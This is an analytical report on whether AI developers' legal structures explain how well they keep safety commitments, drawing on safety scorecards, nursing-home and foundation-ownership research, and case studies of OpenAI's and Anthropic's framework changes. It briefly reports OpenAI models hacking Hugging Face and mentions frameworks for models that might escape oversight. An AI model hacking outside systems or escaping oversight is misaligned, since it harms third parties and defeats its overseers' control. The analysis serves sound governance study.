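The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts read a file on each company, organised into 37 indicators, and gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very powerful AI), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains in their area of expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

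The index mostly measures practice and openness against the reviewers' own standards. It contains some evidence on whether companies kept their promises, such as their Seoul commitments, but a company's grade does not depend on what it promised. Mistral, which promised a safety framework and published none, got the same F for safety frameworks as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never promised one.

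Some indicators have little to do with keeping promises. Companies could earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The table gives the results for the American developers that appear in at least two of the scorecards.

| Company | White House indicators satisfied, on public evidence | Quality of safety framework | Governance part of framework | Future of Life Institute index |
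| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 49% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 35% | 2.28 |
| Google (White House) or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | 12% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | 25% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 15% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | 21% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 16% | 23% | Not graded |
| xAI | Never signed | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |

Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the index but slightly below it on the quality of its framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's text makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The index also counts research and published test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger. How the in-house labs rank therefore depends on whether their promises or their practices are compared.

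The index leaves out Microsoft, which has no controlling founder. In the White House study, Microsoft falls between Google and Meta, which both have controlling founders, so founder control makes no obvious difference there.

### How much the ranking could owe to chance

Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second in the index, followed by Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Nine companies form 36 pairs, so if structure had no effect and every order were equally likely, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places, in either order, one time in 36.

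The nine companies include three Chinese companies and a French one, which work under different laws and have different habits of disclosure. Comparing only the five American companies is fairer, but they form only ten pairs, so the same result would happen by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want odds of less than one in 20 before they take a pattern seriously.

Even one in ten probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats OpenAI and Anthropic as unrelated. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and may have brought with them both its safety practices and the idea of an unusual structure. The three scorecards also don't independently confirm one another, because their graders looked at many of the same companies and documents, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

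The gaps between the companies' scores are more informative than their ranking. Google DeepMind scores 0.27 points below OpenAI and 0.69 above Meta. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab both belong to listed companies that their founders control, and neither has a body to protect its mission. The gap between these two is still more than twice the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which has a different form of control.

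Companies with a mission-protecting body score higher on average, and a defender of the structural explanation could argue that averages are a better test than comparisons between companies with neighbouring scores. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such a body, average 2.47, and the other three American companies, which don't, average 1.33. That difference of 1.14 points is smaller than the 1.36 points between Google DeepMind and xAI, which are both in the second group, and it comes mostly from the low scores of Meta and xAI.

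It is also hard to say whether a gap of 0.27 points, less than one step on the letter scale, means anything. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the reviewers' disagreements with one another.

### Taking structure out of the grade

Another problem with using the index as evidence about structure is that it grades companies partly on their structure. Its governance domain includes an indicator called "Company Structure & Mandate". According to the instructions for reviewers, public benefit corporation (PBC) status or capped profits create legally binding constraints that can override short-term financial pressure. A comparison of structures should test that claim. If a company gets a better grade for being a PBC, that grade cannot be used as proof that PBCs behave better.

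The files that reviewers read also described some companies' structures in more detail than others. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a long description, while the entry for Google DeepMind was "For-profit company (part of Google)". In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's structure as "finetuned" to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind. The 2026 edition dropped that phrase but did not mention that one of the Trust's seats on the board had become vacant in May.

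Readers can estimate a company's score without the governance domain. The overall score is the average of the six domains, so multiplying it by six gives their total, which is 13.68 for OpenAI. The institute publishes each domain only as a letter, and it appears to round down, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is listed as a C (2.0) and not a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's C for governance is therefore a score between 2.0 and 2.3. Subtracting that from 13.68 and dividing by five gives an average of 2.28 to 2.34 for the other five domains.

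| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Score without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 2.53–2.59 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 2.01–2.07 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.84–0.90 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

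The order stays the same. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to between 0.20 and 0.32, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind falls in the same range. So the circular indicator widens Anthropic's lead but does not create the ranking.

Structure also affects the safety frameworks domain, where reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority and Meta for giving its board no power over releases. If that domain is also removed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rank in that order. Without its governance part, the SaferAI evaluation gives OpenAI about 33%, Anthropic 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind 23% each.

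Even after all this, the scores could still be biased because the reviewers knew which company they were grading. A reviewer who admired Anthropic's Trust might have graded Anthropic more generously on everything else.

The rest of the governance domain concerns whistleblowing, where the institute scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Google therefore scored between the two companies with mission-protecting bodies, in a part of governance that any company can improve without changing its legal form. The reviewers marked Google DeepMind down for how it had treated employees who complained, but they criticised OpenAI for the same thing.

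### What else the leaders have in common

Google DeepMind, whose founders failed to get the structure they wanted, is the best available check on whether founders' beliefs explain the scores. In the White House study, Google met only one fewer indicator than Anthropic, which suggests that structure explains little beyond the founders' beliefs. In the index, Google DeepMind is 0.65 points behind Anthropic, so structure could explain more. Both comparisons are imperfect because the White House study graded all of Google, and by 2026 Google DeepMind's founders had been working inside a much larger company for twelve years.

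Timing also counts against the Trust as the explanation for Anthropic's result in the White House study. The study's evidence ended in December 2024, when the Trust had elected only one of Anthropic's directors. The founders may have behaved well because they expected to hand over power, but that would again be a fact about the founders. The timing objection doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose nonprofit had full control of the business throughout the period.

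The number of promises a company has made affects all three scorecards. xAI could not appear in the White House study because it never signed the White House commitments. In the SaferAI evaluation, each additional firm promise can raise a company's score, and the index gives credit for signing voluntary agreements. Scorecards of this kind favor companies that promise a lot, while a tally of breaches is biased against them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised a lot, so they could have earned their high scores even if they broke more promises than a company that made only a few.

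How close a company is to the frontier of AI capability predicts its score at least as well as its structure does. In the White House study, the top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI. Wang and colleagues report that the members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Within the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82% and the other four members 71%. The 33-point gap associated with membership is about three times the 11-point gap associated with structure.

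The index has a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leaders racing hardest toward the frontier, and those four companies take the top four places. Four given companies out of nine would do that by chance once in 126 times, so this is a closer fit than structure, where the chance is one in 36. The institute named these leaders after the grading, so this is not a proper test. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that a company with more capable models has more dangers to test for, more results to publish and more cause to worry about regulation.

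Public scrutiny is harder to account for because it can push scores either way. A famous company is under pressure to publish its policies, and publishing them helps in every scorecard. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, which include the best-known developers, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better.

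Journalists and former employees also uncover more failures at famous companies. The index's whistleblowing file lists disputes at OpenAI, Google and Meta but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, where some reviewers found little to evaluate. OpenAI may therefore score too high on disclosure and too low on incidents, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Laws could have influenced the 2026 index too, since SB 53 had been in force for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The White House study does not have that problem, so it is the better test of voluntary adherence. It is also the scorecard in which OpenAI and Anthropic lead by the least relative to their scores.

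### Do all structures end up serving investors?

Lévesque's report for AI Now, published in November 2026, follows three companies instead of grading many. Lévesque compares the conduct of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their legal structures and concludes that the companies converge on profit despite their different structures. The institute's announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), states the finding more strongly, saying that structures meant to balance commercial aims with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure".

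Her explanation, that the cost of AI forces companies to keep raising money, fits OpenAI and Anthropic but not Alphabet, which has advertising revenue. If Alphabet behaves like the other two, the need to please new investors cannot be the whole cause. Competition is a better candidate, because all three companies face it regardless of their legal form or finances.

Anthropic's finances complicate the argument. Lévesque cites its operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is less than 4% of revenue. Anthropic still needs capital to build computing capacity, but a company that nearly covers its operating costs can refuse an investor more easily than one whose losses exceed its revenue. If companies break promises because of funding pressure, Anthropic should find its promises easier to keep now than in 2023.

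The choice of companies also makes convergence look stronger than it is. Alphabet's lab, OpenAI and Anthropic are the top three in the index, within 0.65 points of one another. Meta is 1.34 points below Anthropic and xAI is 2.01 below. Including them would have shown a much wider range of behavior, although mostly among companies without a mission-protecting body.

Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve any conflict in favor of money is too sweeping. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in early 2026 when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. One such case doesn't show that Anthropic's structure works, but it does show that Anthropic doesn't always put money first. Evidence that all three companies converge on profit cannot show whether they differ in how often they give in to financial pressure, or in how much money it takes.

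She also judges each company by its stated mission of benefiting humanity, which is a broader standard than whether it keeps its safety commitments. A company could put profit first in nearly everything and still publish every test result it had promised, perhaps because its customers insist on seeing them. A company sincerely devoted to humanity could also drop a safety promise it had come to regard as useless.

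The evidence better supports a narrower version of her conclusion, that structure alone does not make a company follow its mission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause, so having a body meant to protect the mission did not prevent a retreat. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to further reduce the incentive to put mission before profit, while giving activist shareholders new ways to push back. Anthropic's listing is a chance to test this. The founders kept control when public investors arrived, so a change of founders would not explain any later decline in the company's record.

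## Evidence on ownership and promise-keeping from other industries

With only six AI companies to compare, chance and the founders' beliefs could explain almost any pattern in their records. Studies of nursing homes, Danish industry and small American benefit corporations have much larger samples, and some address a similar question, whether people who cannot profit from lowering quality are less likely to lower it.

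### Quality that buyers cannot see

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits survive in competition with ordinary businesses because they solve a problem he called "contract failure". Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, explain it with his example of nursing homes. Buyers can normally compare products, agree on a price and check that they got what they paid for. A frail resident can do little of this, and an insurer often pays the bill. A for-profit owner could therefore employ fewer nurses, keep the savings and lose few customers. A nonprofit may make a surplus but cannot pay it out to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cut care.

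AI safety work has the same problem. A chatbot subscriber cannot see whether the developer ran every test it promised or how well it guards the model's weights. Skipping a test saves time and money immediately, and the harm might not appear for years, if ever.

The people at risk from a dangerous model are often not its customers. A nursing home gains business when families trust it, because their relatives would suffer if it had too few nurses. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so an AI developer gains less from being trustworthy than a nursing home does. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) argued that contract failure is really about donors, who pay for something that other people receive. That is closer to the public's position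 on AI safety, but the leading developers now get their money from investors and customers.

Contract failure theory also depends on a ban on paying out profits, which binds neither OpenAI's business nor Anthropic. The executives who decide whether to finish a test may therefore gain a great deal from skipping it. The theory does not apply to some safety commitments, such as a promise to publish test results, because outsiders can check whether the company published them.

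Hansmann himself wrote in a 1981 reply to a critic that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services, such as nursing homes, than for those that rely on donations. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing how much nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating is the wrong test, because a nonprofit's manager may still want to cut corners to expand or to justify a higher salary.

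### Nursing homes with and without profit

The largest body of evidence comes from nursing homes. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies, most of them American, with data from 1965 to 2003. They blacked out the results before deciding which studies to include, so that the findings could not influence the selection. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference.

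The reviewers then pooled the results for the four most common measures of quality.

| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number or training of staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Residents with pressure ulcers | Odds 9% lower | 17% to 2% lower |
| Use of physical restraints | Odds 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Violations found by government inspectors | 10% fewer | 22% fewer to 4% more |

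The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The fourth measure is the closest to adherence, because inspectors check whether a home follows stated rules. Nonprofit homes may well do better on it, but the pooled data are also compatible with no difference. The clearest nonprofit advantage is in staffing, at about 25 extra minutes of care per resident per day. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a well-resourced safety team.

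These studies deal with selection only in part. The better ones adjusted for residents' age, illness, dementia and source of payment, but they could not adjust for the owners' motives. A church that wants to look after old people well will probably set up a nonprofit and also hire more nurses, but it might have hired just as many if it had run the home as a business. The same confounder makes Anthropic's record hard to interpret. Comondore and colleagues point out that nobody has run a randomised trial of ownership or is likely to.

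The results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. The reviewers tested whether year, country or quality of adjustment explained the variation, and none did. Later research from other countries is just as mixed. In Germany, *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 homes and found that for-profit homes were worse in five of six quality categories. They also charged about 10% less, so lower prices may explain some of the gap. A Swedish study, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. In Ontario, *Factors associated with pressure ulcer and dehydration in long-term care settings* found more pressure ulcers in nonprofit and municipal homes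 than in for-profit ones, the opposite of the pooled result.

Nonprofit ownership therefore seems to improve care modestly on average, and not at all in some places. Nursing homes are also small local businesses that do not need to raise billions from investors, so even this advantage might not hold for a company that does.

### When private equity buys the home

Private equity funds buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to make them more profitable. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied what happened to patients when these funds bought nursing homes. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that the funds bought. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and counted deaths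 during the stay and the 90 days after it.

The researchers compared each home with its own past, which removes any lasting difference between the homes that private equity funds bought and the rest. On this comparison, deaths rose by about 2%. But the purchased homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which would hide part of any harm. To correct for this, the researchers used how far each patient lived from a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, but this distance appears to be unrelated to how sick they are. With this correction, they found that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by 11%.

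Other changes at the homes fit that result. Nursing assistants, who give most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Official quality ratings fell, and interest payments more than tripled.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between nonprofit and for-profit homes, and the researchers found no sign that the homes had been getting worse before the purchase. But funds chose larger homes in cities with more lucrative patients, and the effect might differ in homes they passed over. Smaller studies have had less negative results. Gupta and colleagues report that one study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of lower quality, and that another found private equity led to more nursing where homes faced strong competition.

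All these homes were for-profit before and after the purchase, so the study is not direct evidence about legal form. It shows that quality can fall when control passes to owners with a stronger and more immediate interest in profit. That supports one part of the case for OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures, which is that it matters how much the people in control stand to gain. It also suggests that ordinary companies can differ greatly depending on who owns them, as Meta and Google DeepMind do on the scorecards.

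AI investors have less power than a private equity fund, which controls the whole business and can cut staff directly, but they can apply pressure in other ways. Quality fell mainly in the nursing homes with larger debts and other liabilities. A developer whose funding depends on meeting revenue targets, as part of Anthropic's does, might be similarly tempted to save on work that customers cannot see.

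### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI's ownership structure is more like that of the Danish brewer Carlsberg or the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk than that of a nursing home. A foundation controls each company, while other shareholders own part of it. Such foundations are common in northern Europe. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Denmark has about 1,400 of them and that they account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and roughly half of its research and development.

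Economists long expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because a foundation's directors choose their own successors and have no personal stake in profit. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) tested this with accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. The foundation-owned ones did slightly better than those with personal owners or dispersed shareholders. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018), which also used Danish data, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less, and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

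Stable leadership could help a company keep a promise whose benefits lie far in the future. But a foundation that rarely replaces managers may also keep a manager who breaks the promise.

One study comes closer to measuring responsible conduct by comparing companies in 28 countries on environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which investors use to judge corporate responsibility. According to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a summary by one of the researchers, foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones. But ESG scores have much the same weakness as the AI scorecards. Companies earn points for policies and disclosure as well as conduct, and may earn governance points for the ownership structure itself.

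None of this research eliminates selection bias. Founders often give a company to a foundation to keep outsiders from taking control after they die, and the company is usually already successful. Foundation-owned companies therefore start with an advantage. Thomsen's sample of the largest companies also leaves out any that stayed small because a foundation owned them. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

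A more basic limit is that most of these foundations seldom have to choose between their mission and profit. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on scientific research, so it can fund more research when the brewery earns more. Higher profits would likewise help the OpenAI Foundation fund its grants for curing diseases. To protect safety, however, it might have to stop the company from earning money, and the Danish figures on profit and growth cannot show whether a foundation would do that.

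Hwang and Lund argue that such companies work because a sincere purpose can replace supervision by shareholders. In their view, it gives managers direction, motivates employees and encourages people inside and outside the company to object when the company strays from that purpose. They add that a purpose is convincing only if the company gives up some profit for it, and that a law forcing every company to adopt one would make it less convincing. The theory fits Anthropic, their opening example, whose staff often joined because of its mission. But Hwang and Lund acknowledge that success is hard to quantify and that their evidence for it is partly anecdotal.

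Raising money is the other difficulty. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) warns that foundation-owned companies may run short of capital if they cannot sell shares to the public. Novo Nordisk solved this with two share classes, which let its foundation keep control with a minority stake, and OpenAI's Class N shares serve a similar purpose. A foundation can therefore stay in control while its company raises a great deal of money. But Novo Nordisk is also one of the most profitable drug companies in Europe and can pay for much of its research from sales, while OpenAI still depends on investors.

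Foundations that control companies also do not always use their power. The foundation that owns most of the French company Pierre Fabre states that it takes no direct part in managing the company. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey wanted to sell its shares, but state authorities stopped it. Hwang and Lund cite two scholars who think that intervention left both the public and the shareholders worse off. The case is still a useful precedent for OpenAI, whose Foundation could also decide to give up control.

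### Benefit corporations and their missing reports

There is much less evidence on PBCs, but one study measured whether they kept a specific legal promise. Most state laws require a benefit corporation to publish a yearly report on the good it has done. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray searched in July 2014 for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three no longer existed as separate active companies. Of the other 100, eight had a report. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to comply.

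He searched every page of the companies' websites and wrote to the companies without one. He did this within one week so that word would not spread and prompt companies to produce a report just for him. Only two of the 24 companies without a website replied, and both admitted they had no report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply raises the rate only to about 10%.

Many of these companies were tiny. One representative said her company was still in a pilot phase without revenue, although the law makes no exception for that. Most states also set no specific penalty for failing to report. Murray had no comparison group, since ordinary corporations do not have to produce such a report, so his figures cannot show that benefit corporations are less reliable than other companies. But people who choose this form presumably care about its purpose more than most founders do. If so few of them met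 one of its simplest requirements, the form probably does little to make a company keep its promises when nobody enforces them.

Murray's result suggests that missing reports are common among benefit corporations, and OpenAI apparently still owes one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have far more lawyers than most benefit corporations and far more people watching them, and a company of OpenAI's size can hardly blame a missing report on a lack of staff.

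If PBC status forced companies to sacrifice much profit, investors should avoid PBCs or demand a better price. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied venture capital investments in PBCs. They found that investors increasingly believe PBCs can earn an acceptable return, and argue that PBC status may be only a secondary factor in the decision to invest. Investors may think that a good mission attracts customers and staff, or they may expect the legal duty to make no difference. Either way, they do not seem to fear that directors will use the duty in ways that lose them a lot of money. Dorff and colleagues also expected investment to stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time, so their results may not apply to a company as large as Anthropic.

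*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) is the study most relevant to Anthropic since its listing. It identifies 19 public benefit corporations (PBCs) that were or had been listed, matches each with 20 ordinary corporations of similar size from the same state, and compares their charters, 359 in all. Some PBCs had added several provisions to strengthen their commitment to the mission, others had added none, and most were in between. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBCs were more likely to add them. Matching makes the two groups similar in size and age but doesn't account for founders' beliefs, and a strong charter might reflect a committed founder or just a good lawyer.

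Dammann's study, the best recent evidence on listed PBCs, examined what companies wrote rather than what they did, so it cannot show whether PBCs behave better. The legal scholars Fisch and Davidoff Solomon question whether the PBC form has much value at a listed company, since shareholders can now abandon it so freely.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for nonprofits without investors. Nonprofit nursing homes do modestly better than for-profit ones, mainly in staffing, though this may be because of who founds them rather than the structure itself. No leading AI developer has had this structure since OpenAI gave it up in 2019.

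Foundation control, OpenAI's present structure, has a good record of keeping large companies stable and profitable for decades. This suggests that such a structure can survive commercial pressure, but there is little evidence on whether foundations make companies keep promises that cost them money. There is no comparable evidence for PBC status, and Murray's results are discouraging. None of these studies covers a close equivalent of Anthropic's Trust. The private equity results make it plausible that trustees without a financial stake would choose more careful directors, but nobody has tested this on a group of companies.

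Even a real effect might be impossible to detect among AI developers. Nonprofit nursing homes had about 11% more or better-trained staff than for-profit homes, and it took dozens of studies to establish that. On the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta scores twice as high as xAI, although neither has a mission-protecting body. If nonprofit control improved an AI company's record by as little as it improves nursing-home staffing, differences that large would hide the effect.

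## What happened to commitments when a company's structure changed

Gupta and colleagues compared each nursing home with its own past, and a similar comparison is possible for AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all changed structure since 2023, while Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk stayed in charge. If a company kept its promises less well after such a change, its founder's beliefs would be unlikely to explain the decline.

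The weakness of this design is that much else changed too. Competition grew, California and the EU passed laws, and the models became far more capable. The last change may matter most, because a promise to hold back a dangerous model requires no sacrifice until a company has one. A company that made the promise in 2023 and weakened it in 2026 may have done so because the promise had become harder to keep, whatever the company's legal form.

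Researchers deal with this problem by adding a comparison group that did not change, a method called difference in differences. Google DeepMind and Meta kept the same owners while facing the same competition and technical progress as the companies that changed structure. If their commitments weakened just as much, the structural changes were probably not the cause. With so few companies, the method can give only a rough answer.

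### OpenAI loosened its rules before it restructured

The most important change to OpenAI's safety framework came in April 2025, six months before the company's restructuring in October, which is evidence against the restructuring having weakened its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. After the change, it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

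OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the exception for rivals narrower than that summary suggests. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

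The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version better organised and welcomes its attention to the risks of models used inside the company. But the post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The nonprofit had full control of the business in April 2025, and that did not prevent the loosening. But OpenAI was planning to end that control at the time and did not drop the plan until May, so its managers may already have been acting as if the nonprofit would soon be a minority shareholder. A comparison that starts from the legal date of the restructuring would miss any such effect.

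The framework's text stayed the same for at least ten months after the restructuring, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The table compares the two frameworks.

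| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and other loss of control |
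| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that are a substantial advance | Covers some cases, where a model might escape oversight |
| Most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | Promised for some models, "when available and feasible" | Optional |

The coalition is right that the new document lacks the explicit promise to halt development. OpenAI may approve further development where the risk is acceptable, which suggests a halt where it isn't, but this is much weaker than an explicit promise. But the new document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. The older promise of outside testing was so heavily qualified that making it optional changed less than the coalition's comparison suggests.

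The promise to halt development is missing from OpenAI's newer document, which California can fine it for violating. Anthropic made a similar choice shortly before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the watchdog group The Midas Project. Anthropic, which had not changed its legal form, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law that was much thinner than its voluntary policy and contained no binding safeguards. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own written rules gives all of them a reason to write fewer rules, and this explains both documents better than OpenAI's restructuring does.

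### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a little over three months after the restructuring, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model at that level internally on a large scale. These safeguards protect against harm the model might cause on its own, without a malicious user. As Gallagher points out, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

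OpenAI said in its defence that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

The framework's text mostly supports the critics. It mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the danger from such models, which gives OpenAI's reading some basis, but it lists the safeguards without that condition. And if OpenAI could not measure long-range autonomy, it could not show that the model lacked it. In its framework for regulators, published three months later, OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The same caution would have required the safeguards in February.

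OpenAI therefore probably breached its framework, though the breach is hard to connect to the restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee could have delayed the model, but outsiders don't know whether it considered the dispute. OpenAI also had no model with a High cybersecurity rating before October 2025, so nobody can tell whether the older, fully nonprofit-controlled company would have applied the rule more strictly.

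### Astra and the promised revision

The most demanding rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of "Critical" models until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, these are models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. The rule became relevant on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. OpenAI was also dealing with a July breach in which other OpenAI models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

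According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

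Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. By mid-August it had described stricter isolation for its models and new monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. OpenAI can argue that this was enough for development to continue. But the framework contained no Critical standard against which outsiders could check the new measures. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it "expected" to update the framework before any model reached this level, which was more a forecast than a promise. It did not make the update, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them.

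OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for documented safety arguments before any large reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards, but no revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

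The August pause is evidence against the idea that restructuring made OpenAI unwilling to slow down. OpenAI says the pause delayed research and cost a great deal, and it happened under a structure that critics consider weaker than the old one. But the structure may have had little to do with the pause, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach and neither announcement mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

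### Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic published its original Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment remained through version 2.2, but Anthropic dropped it when it replaced that version with 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

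The Trust gained its board majority around the time of the withdrawal, though the exact order is unclear. The majority began after May 2025, when the Trust had elected only two directors, and ended when Jay Kreps resigned a year later. If it began before February 24, a board chosen mostly by the Trust either accepted the withdrawal or failed to stop it. If it began later, the Trust had been slow to use its power. Neither sequence fits the prediction that a company keeps more of its commitments as the body protecting its mission grows stronger. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was a bad one.

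Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that it distorted Anthropic's judgment about its own models. Gallagher quotes him as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to such capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

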